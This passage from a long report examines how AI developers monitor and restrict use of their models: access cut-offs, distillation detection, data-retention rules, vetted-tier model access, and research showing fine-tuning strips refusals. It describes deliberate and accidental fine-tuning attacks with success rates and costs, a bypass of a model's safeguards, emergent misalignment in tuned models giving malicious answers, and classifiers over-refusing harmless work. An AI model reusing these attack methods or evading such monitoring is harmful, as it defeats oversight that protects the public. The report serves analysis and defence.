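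OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

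In practice, OpenAI only withheld new models temporarily. That is much easier than removing models customers already rely on, and it still gives the other company a reason to negotiate. OpenAI says the new agreement strengthens protections on how its models and their outputs may be used, and that technical progress by both companies made the agreement possible. But Clubic points out that almost nothing is known about these protections, so nobody outside the two companies can judge whether OpenAI gained any control.

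OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. TechCrunch speculated, according to Clubic, that OpenAI did not want to abandon a popular programming tool while trying to increase its revenue before going public. If that is right, a developer's willingness to withdraw a model depends on its finances as well as its contracts.

The cut-off would also have had limited effects. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of the editor's user traffic. It also reports that users could still have reached the models from inside Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

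OpenAI would then have dealt with each programmer separately and could have identified and banned any of them. But Cursor's software would still have sent the prompts and received the answers. If OpenAI was worried about what SpaceX might do with those answers, the cut-off would have solved only part of the problem.

Truell objected that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business. SpaceX competes with OpenAI through xAI, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI was enforcing its terms of service or putting pressure on a rival. Customers who fear losing access for commercial reasons have a reason to keep several suppliers, which makes the threat of cutting them off less effective.

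Developers can also withdraw a model from everyone. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to retire several older models from its API. OpenAI gave six months' notice, and after the deadline any request for these models will return an error. Stopping a model is technically simple as long as the developer runs it. Developers give long notice because honest customers have built products that depend on the model.

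### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can't take back the answers a model has already given, even by withdrawing access immediately, and customers can use those answers to train another model. Training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News (2026) reports the same totals and notes that Anthropic prohibits the use of its services in China, where all three companies are based. Customer selection had therefore failed to keep out thousands of fraudulent accounts.

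AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* reports more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for MiniMax, more than 3.4 million for Moonshot and more than 150,000 for DeepSeek. On these figures, MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Much of the copying concerned programming and tool use, the same skills that made Claude useful to GTG-1002.

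Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 667 per account. The exchanges were probably spread unevenly, but the average shows why limiting each account doesn't help much. Over a month, 667 exchanges is about 22 a day, which is modest for a programmer who uses an agent. Under a cap of 100 a day, an account would reach that average in a week. If Anthropic halved what each account could do, a copier could compensate by opening twice as many accounts.

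GTG-1002's speed made it much easier to notice than a copier. At two requests a second, it would have made 667 requests in less than six minutes. A copier has no need to hurry on any one account, so the developer has to recognise that thousands of apparently unrelated customers are part of the same operation.

The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* summarises Anthropic's response. The company now checks more carefully who opens an account, which makes new accounts harder to obtain. It uses classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" to detect copying, and shares technical signs of copying with other companies and the authorities. It has also made Claude's outputs less useful for unauthorised training. The article doesn't report how well these measures work, and the last one might also make the outputs less useful to some honest customers.

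Anthropic argues that copying is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a copied model may lack the safeguards of the original. The copier holds the weights of its new model, so Anthropic can't filter that model's traffic or ban its users. Shevlane had this kind of problem in mind when he argued that developers need to control reproduction as well as use.

The size of the danger is less clear. The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the three companies' models improved, and Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in stopping competitors from learning from Claude. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where standard industry practice begins. Using false accounts to get around a regional ban is easy to condemn, but it is harder to decide what a paying customer may learn from Claude's answers. The developer will usually set that rule in a contract.

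To enforce such a rule, the developer has to keep the traffic of many accounts and compare their behaviour over weeks or months.

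## A model sold through other companies' clouds: Anthropic's data retention rule

Comparing the traffic of many accounts is harder when another company serves the model. Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose clouds already hold their data. Amazon sells it through Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that with every earlier Claude model on Bedrock, prompts and answers stayed inside Amazon's cloud and Anthropic never saw them. This guarantee helped Bedrock pass companies' legal and security reviews, but it also meant Anthropic could not have noticed a group like GTG-1002 working through Bedrock.

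On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring all prompts and answers for its most capable models to be stored for at least 30 days, whichever platform customers used. Customers objected, and by late November Anthropic was offering some of them a version in which they keep the data themselves.

### Who holds the traffic

Who can see a request depends on the service as well as the cloud. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud company processes the data on Amazon's Bedrock and on Google's managed version of Claude. Anthropic processes the data on Microsoft's Foundry and on separate services it runs within Amazon's and Google's clouds. Amazon and Google customers can therefore buy the same model with or without Anthropic handling their traffic.

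Zero data retention goes further. Anthropic doesn't store prompts or answers after returning the response, so neither company has stored traffic to examine later. Classifiers can still check a request while the model is working on it. Anthropic also makes exceptions, and may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it.

The exceptions don't help against an operation like GTG-1002's, in which each request looks innocent, because no copies of the requests remain by the time anyone suspects a pattern.

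### What a single request can reveal

| Misuse | Evidence in one request | Evidence across many requests |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request for a working cyberattack | The harmful aim, which a classifier can block | Little more |
| Repeated attempts to get past a filter | One failed or successful attempt | Hundreds of similar attempts |
| Espionage or data extortion | A routine technical task | A campaign against several organisations |
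| Use of a stolen login | An ordinary request from a paying customer | A sudden change in that customer's behaviour |
| A company's own agent exceeding its instructions | One step of a normal-looking task | A series of steps towards systems it has no permission to enter |

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives repeated attempts and espionage campaigns as reasons for the rule. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The true chance is probably lower because real attempts resemble one another. A developer that notices the repetition can also close the account long before the last attempt.

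This example is weaker than it looks because the filter will flag most of the failed attempts, and Anthropic may keep flagged conversations even under zero data retention. The espionage example is stronger because the separate tasks may never trigger a filter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

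The risk of stolen logins is perhaps the best reason to store a trusted company's traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse has involved credentials taken from business customers. In such cases the account belongs to a real company that has passed every check, so only a change in how the account is used shows that someone else is using it.

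### The rule and how Bedrock applies it

Anthropic calls a Claude model a Covered Model if it considers the model substantially more capable than earlier generations and more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic added the latest two on 9 November 2026. For these models, Anthropic or the cloud company must keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then delete them, unless a safety investigation or the law requires longer storage. Customers with zero data retention can keep using older models as before.

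Anthropic prepared the rule well in advance. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company had finished an internal report by early April on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic acknowledged the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

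Anthropic has explained its choice of 30 days less well. It says that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time", but it doesn't argue for 30 days in particular, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out. Keeping data longer would let the company detect slower operations but would also expose more customer data in a leak.

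Suppose that, at launch, a bank had set its Bedrock account to zero data retention. Bedrock would have blocked any request to Fable 5 from the bank's programmers, according to the June version of *Data retention*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Bedrock compared the account's setting with those the model accepted, and Fable 5 accepted only the one that let Amazon share the data with the model's developer.

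The bank could then change the setting for its whole account or for a single project. This did not expose its traffic with older models, because Bedrock applied each model's own data rules. The bank's administrators could also forbid everyone in the organisation to change it. AWS warned in the launch announcement that once customers opted in, their data would leave its "data and security boundary".

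This was an unusual technical control. Anthropic could make the model unavailable until the bank agreed to reveal its traffic, but it could not force the bank to agree. It also relied on Amazon's software to refuse the request.

Amazon no longer shares the data with Anthropic. The current version of AWS's *Data retention* instead requires customers to permit review by Amazon, which stores the traffic for up to 30 days. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that automated systems analyse all of this traffic, Amazon's staff may read whatever a classifier flags, and Amazon can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or doesn't answer its questions.

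Anthropic therefore requires monitoring on Bedrock but leaves the work to Amazon. Amazon may do it well, since it also knows a lot about how its customers use the rest of its cloud. But if an operation used Bedrock, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own platform, each company would see only part of it, and none could recognise the whole unless they shared what they found.

For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. This protects customers' privacy better, but leaves Amazon with less evidence of patterns across requests.

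### Why customers objected

Much of the criticism in June concerned who would receive the data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that Bedrock was valuable because it was neutral ground between companies and model developers. The new rule also gave Anthropic access to customers' data. A regulated customer would have to revise its contracts and records and reconsider its legal basis for every use of the model. American health privacy law also requires hospitals to have a special agreement with anyone who handles patient data, and a hospital might have had one with Amazon but not with Anthropic.

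European customers also worried that American authorities could demand the stored data from Anthropic. That concern is reasonable, but Amazon is also an American company, so Bedrock's customers already faced a similar risk and the rule added to it.

Farris's criticism of the launch itself was better founded. Amazon activated the sharing option at the same moment as the models, without warning security teams. It also logged changes to the option separately from ordinary Bedrock activity, so for a time some customers' existing alarms could miss an employee who turned it on.

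*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that even Microsoft, which sells Claude through Foundry, restricted its employees' use of the models. Customers also had alternatives. OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible users of its most advanced models, and in August it announced Private Safety Processing, a system for running safety checks without having to keep customers' prompts and answers.

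Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a method that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while a model processes them. If it works, no one at OpenAI could read them at any stage, and any filter would have to run inside the sealed system.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the data themselves. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Most of the complaints Anthropic describes were about where the data would be stored and who would read it, and few were about automated monitoring itself.

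EFS stores prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans this store for patterns that suggest cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or stolen credentials. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the scans, and the data never leaves its environment. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software would run "occasional 15-minute scans".

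When the software finds suspicious conversations, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) lists its contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the conversations. The customer's security team uses the identifiers to find and read the conversations, then reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations.

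| Arrangement | Who stores the traffic | Who can read flagged conversations | What Anthropic receives or keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock in June 2026 | Anthropic, for up to 30 days | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | All prompts and answers |
| Bedrock's current standard terms | Amazon, for up to 30 days | Amazon's reviewers | No prompts or answers |
| Temporary zero data retention on Anthropic's platform | Nobody, apart from exceptions such as flagged traffic | Approved reviewers, if Anthropic keeps the conversation | Only the exceptions |
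| EFS | The customer, for 30 days | The customer's security team | Alerts and other data about the monitoring |

EFS entered public beta on 23 November for eligible customers. Help Net Security reports that it works on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform, including the version on Amazon's cloud, and that support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. EFS is meant for organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make it difficult to let Anthropic store their data. Anthropic contacts those it considers eligible, and others can apply. It doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

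In the meantime, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention for their own internal business applications. The offer runs until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock. So for almost three months, some customers could use the Fable models with no stored record, although Anthropic had justified the retention rule by saying live checks were not enough. The classifiers and usage rules still applied to these customers, and Anthropic kept the right to end the arrangement if someone misused it. Anthropic evidently considered the remaining risk acceptable for companies it knew.

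EFS also relies on Anthropic knowing its customers. If a thief has stolen a bank's login, or one of the bank's agents is breaking into an internal database, the bank wants to stop the misuse as much as Anthropic does, and its staff can interpret the evidence better than an outsider could. But if the customer is the attacker, the detailed evidence goes to the attacker's security team. Anthropic would have to decide whether to close the account based only on its alert and perhaps a false report from the customer.

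The scans may also be less useful for detecting an operation that involves several unrelated companies, since each company's conversations are stored separately. Anthropic can presumably compare the alerts, but not the conversations that triggered them. This limitation matters less while EFS is only for selected businesses, because people who open thousands of fraudulent accounts are unlikely to qualify.

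Help Net Security says that companies must now find staff to handle the alerts. A large bank already has a team for this, but a smaller firm might leave the alerts unread. Anthropic called the system state of the art but did not include detection or false-alarm rates in its announcement, so customers can't yet estimate how much work it will create or how much misuse it will miss.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

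Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with strict classifiers, and offers Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a few vetted organisations. When the classifiers flag a Fable user's request as dangerous in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, the response comes from Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company wanted both. It claims Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Defenders and attackers often make the same requests, so Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, such as some ordinary debugging.

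Anthropic vets organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity, before giving them Mythos. Because it has already investigated each organisation, it no longer has to work out each user's purpose from the text of a request. The two sets of safeguards also show that a developer can give customers different levels of access without training separate models.

Vetting can't detect a stolen login or a partner's employee with bad intentions, and the thief or employee would reach the version with fewer safeguards. This is probably the best reason for applying the retention rule to Mythos too, even though Anthropic chose its users individually. Anthropic kept this division in later versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as generally available and Mythos 5.1 as restricted to vetted partners in areas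 such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

OpenAI rates the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical", the level above "High". Like Anthropic, it relies on filtering for the public and on customer selection for specialists. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full capabilities.

### The suspension of June 2026

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time,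 so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order also affected access through other companies' clouds. InfoQ reports that Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke every user's access to the two models, while older models remained available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic said it would restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible, and Amazon later announced that the model was back on Bedrock.

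The government had acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic also shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the findings (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

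This evidence suggests that the government overreacted to that finding, although most of the evidence comes from Anthropic or people it consulted. It doesn't show that Fable's safeguards would have withstood a more serious attack. Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

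The suspension shows that a developer can quickly withdraw a model from other companies' clouds if those companies cooperate. Anthropic could select customers much less precisely, because it could identify accounts but the order depended on the nationality of the person using each one. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June, before it lifted the controls on Fable. These organisations may have regained access first partly because a short list of vetted organisations is easier to check than the general public.

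### Governments as customers and regulators

The US government also receives special access. After the suspension, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, so the agencies could test both before release. It also promised to assign technical staff to work with the testers and to tell the government quickly about significant ways around its safeguards.

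Classified use would be harder to control than this testing, because an agency may not be able to let a developer's staff read its traffic. If the model stayed in a cloud that the developer or a trusted partner operated, the developer's classifiers could still run, and the developer could correct or withdraw the model. If the agency ran the weights on its own isolated network, the developer would have to rely mainly on the model's trained behaviour and a contract.

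A contract could prohibit certain uses or require the agency to leave the safety systems in place, but the agency might be the only party able to see whether it was complying. EFS has a similar weakness because the customer reviews its own conversations, though Anthropic at least receives an alert from software it designed.

A government customer can also put pressure on a developer in ways that a bank can't. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026. In a dispute, the developer might have to enforce its contract against the same government that decides who may use its models.

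## Customer fine-tuning at OpenAI: how it weakens safety training

In the cases so far, customers used a model as its developer had trained it. A fine-tuning API, such as the one OpenAI is now closing, also lets them change the model's behavior by training it further on their own examples. Researchers have shown that a customer can damage a model's safety training this way, on purpose or by accident.

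### What the customer uploads and what OpenAI keeps

Suppose a furniture shop wants a model that answers complaints in the shop's own style. The shop uploads a file of example conversations, each with a general instruction to the model, a buyer's message and the reply the shop wants. OpenAI trains a copy of the model on the file and gives the shop an address where its software can send requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains that customers never receive the weights, even those of their own copies. When the researchers used the service, the only setting they could change was how many times the training went through the file.

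Fine-tuning makes replies like the shop's more likely, just as OpenAI's safety training made refusals of harmful requests more likely. Both change the same weights, so the shop can unintentionally undo some of that safety training.

OpenAI lets the customer decide what the last stage of training teaches, but it keeps most of its other controls. It screens the uploaded examples for harmful content. It also runs the fine-tuned copy of the model, so it can see and filter the traffic, and it can delete the copy or close the customer's account.

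### Damage from ordinary data

Qi and colleagues tested whether harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of general instructions with helpful answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API for one pass over each dataset, and did the same on their own machines with Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

Qi and colleagues sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after the training, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, counting only answers that scored 5.

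| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own general instruction to the model.

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget part of its earlier training as it learns something new, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training a model to be helpful makes it less harmless. After training on harmless data, the models were more likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds of harmful requests. The models generally lost more of their safety training when the researchers trained in larger steps or on smaller batches of examples,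 so a customer who chose settings carelessly could do more damage than a careful one using the same data.

An honest customer may not notice that fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a model to teach high-school students and assumes the original safety training still works. The company would test whether the model explains algebra well, but probably wouldn't ask it for help with fraud.

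These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues later trained GPT-4o on about 1,000 ordinary examples through OpenAI's API (*No, of course I can!*, 2025). The tuned model complied with 4.3% of harmful requests, compared with 8.6% for the original. The researchers suspect that OpenAI moderates tuned models more strictly than untuned ones. If so, the training may still have weakened GPT-4o's refusals while a filter blocked the resulting harmful answers. Either way, a harmless dataset won't necessarily affect a newer OpenAI model as Alpaca affected GPT-3.5 Turbo.

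### Training a model to refuse less

Some customers want to weaken refusals for a good reason. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer program. A company whose users keep running into this problem, called over-refusal, may well try to remove it through fine-tuning.

OpenAI's service offered preference tuning, a method suited to reducing over-refusal. The customer uploads two answers to each request and marks one as better. In this case, the customer would mark a helpful answer as better than a refusal. The usual technique is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

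In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that they ran on their own machines. They used a test of 250 safe questions that models often mistake for dangerous ones. The original model wrongly refused 22 of them (8.8%). After preference tuning on questions it had wrongly refused, it refused only one (0.4%). On a separate set of 300 harmful requests, the tuned model complied with 87.33%, up from 11.33% before tuning.

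A customer who checked only for over-refusal would have considered this a success. The improvement may be slightly overstated, because the model had apparently trained on some of the test questions. It had not trained on the harmful requests, so the overlap doesn't affect the more worrying result.

### Why the damage spreads to harmful requests

DPO trains the model to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

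$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y^+$ is the better answer and $y^-$ is the worse one. The original model gives answer $y$ to request $x$ with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$, and the model in training, whose weights are $\theta$, gives it with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in probability affects the loss.

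The first fraction measures how much more probable the better answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the worse answer. The loss falls as the first grows relative to the second, so training can succeed by making the helpful answer more probable, the refusal less probable, or both.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, both fractions equal 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is about 0.69. If training then makes the refusal 22,000 times less probable but leaves the probability of the helpful answer unchanged, the bracket rises to about 10 and the loss falls to about 0.31, even though the model is no better at answering.

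Training often can't make the helpful answer much likelier, because the original model already gave it a high probability and a probability can't exceed 1, but it can keep making the refusal less likely. When Yoon and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on another small set of harmless requests, the helpful answers stayed likely throughout, while the refusals became steadily less likely.

Refusals of harmful requests also became less likely, although the training data contained no harmful requests. This is probably because a model refuses harmless and harmful requests in much the same way. The same stock sentence made up 38.4% of GPT-4o's responses to the 300 harmful test requests. Training that makes such a sentence unlikely after a question about a stuck program can also make it unlikely after a request for malware.

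When the worse answers in the GPT-4o training data were refusals, the harmful compliance rate was 59.1%. The rate was 21.0% when Yoon and colleagues replaced the refusals with another kind of worse answer. The large increase therefore came mainly from training against refusals, and much less from preference tuning in general.

They also measured how closely the weight changes from harmless preference tuning matched the changes that would make the model answer or refuse harmful requests. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), the similarity was 0.158 for answering and −0.135 for refusing. For ordinary fine-tuning on similar data, it was 0.072 and 0.009. These similarities are weak, but their signs fit the explanation, and many small steps in a slightly harmful direction can add up.

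This kind of damage is hard to prevent by inspecting the data, because the examples are harmless and an honest customer could have submitted the same ones.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but it can also make the model give harmful answers that nobody asked for. Betley and colleagues reported this second effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later version of which appeared in *Nature*. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. After this training, the model sometimes gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

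In the best-known result, about 20% of the tuned model's answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that this figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. That is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved across a range of questions, though it is still far too high for a product.

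Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the same programming requests had secure answers. In the other, the answers were insecure, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second control contained the same flawed code as the original dataset, this suggests that the misaligned model had learned something from the apparent malicious intention behind secretly giving users flawed code.

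Later experiments found some misalignment in models trained on the teaching examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that these models still wrote insecure code about as often as the misaligned models did. When the instructions mentioned a class on cybersecurity, a small share of their answers to general questions became misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues measured a similar effect in GPT-4.1, whose misalignment rate was close to zero on ordinary questions but 7.1% on questions worded like the teaching examples. GPT-4o's rate in the same test was only 0.3%.

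#### What the model seems to learn

The leading explanation comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into many simpler patterns, to look for patterns that had become stronger during the harmful training. The most important one was usually active when the model read toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the tuned models behave better.

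On this account, a model learns from internet text to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. If someone then trains it to give bad answers, imitating villains helps it predict those answers. The training therefore makes the model imitate villains more, and it picks up their other habits too.

Wang and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment didn't depend on training with computer code. Training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also produced it, while training on correct advice about the same subjects didn't. It also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't be only a loss of safety training.

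Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related patterns in four models with published weights. Strengthening a single pattern made normal models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. They traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. So misalignment seems to depend on training the model to give bad answers as an assistant, rather than just on text about villains.

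The original model may also influence which questions get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how aligned a fine-tuned model's answer to a question would be from the model's internal activity on that question before fine-tuning. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens tendencies the model already had.

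#### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that much of the problem comes from training for too long. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then tried to reproduce it in 12 models with published weights. Only two became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three more did in one. The two consistent cases were both very large models, with more than 200 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

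The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training early would have prevented it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't stop OpenAI's training partway, so they had GPT-4o learn in much smaller steps. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the model's performance on the task.

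This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' explanation, which is more about what the model learns than when. But early stopping is a less complete solution than the title *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned by their measure, and early stopping never prevented this while keeping 90% of task performance. Their test includes questions about harm and human safety, so in some of those failures the models were simply doing what they had been trained to do.

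The connection with model size matters for OpenAI because customers of a fine-tuning API typically train large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that all four large models it tested became less aligned after training on insecure code, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were fine-tuned through OpenAI's API.

#### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

A little further fine-tuning can appear to repair the damage. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o model on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to almost zero. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

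Dubiński and colleagues are less optimistic. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to general questions stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, with only 20% insecure code in the data.

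An attempt to repair a misaligned GPT-4o with 10,000 helpful conversations worked comparatively well. The misalignment rate with the coding instruction fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

A software company that tuned a model on flawed code could test it with general questions and find nothing wrong, but its programmers would get misaligned answers when they used the model for code. Customers need to test a tuned model in the setting where they plan to use it. A developer that tests every customer's model with the same questions will miss some of the damage.

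### Deliberate attacks

Starting in 2023, researchers have also used fine-tuning APIs to remove refusals on purpose. Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful compliance rate from 1.8% to 88.8% with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Zhan and colleagues reached up to 95% with 340 examples in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023). Pelrine and colleagues removed core safeguards from GPT-4 in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023). These results are historical, because OpenAI has since replaced the models and defences tested.

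In a later attack, Kazdan and colleagues raised GPT-4o's rate from 8.6% to 57%, and OpenAI paid them a bug bounty for reporting it. In 2026, Yoon and colleagues reached rates between 54.8% and 81.7% on four OpenAI models, spending at most $1.70 per model.

Yoon and colleagues report how many times higher each rate was than before tuning, which implies that the four models started at roughly 6% to 12%. Tuning can remove a model's refusals without making it much weaker. After tuning, their GPT-4o's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 86.3% to 92.2%, though its score for following precise instructions fell from 91.1% to 82.3%.

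### What the scores measure

These experiments measure a model's willingness to answer, but they don't show whether the answers would help anyone do harm. A model that agrees to explain how to make a poison may give useless instructions or repeat information found in any encyclopaedia. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent quizzes for people without biology training came closer to measuring real harm because they compared what people could do with and without the model. None of the fine-tuning studies made this comparison.

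The scores also depend on the judgement of another model, GPT-5-mini, which Yoon and colleagues used to decide which answers were harmful. They compared its decisions with those of two people on 288 answers. It agreed with one person 82.3% of the time and with the other 81.2%, while the two people agreed with each other 76.0% of the time. The model was therefore about as reliable as a human judge, but people often disagree about what counts as a harmful answer.

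Small differences between scores, such as 55% for one tuned model and 59% for another, therefore don't matter much. But an increase from 11% to 87% is far too large to come from disagreements between judges.

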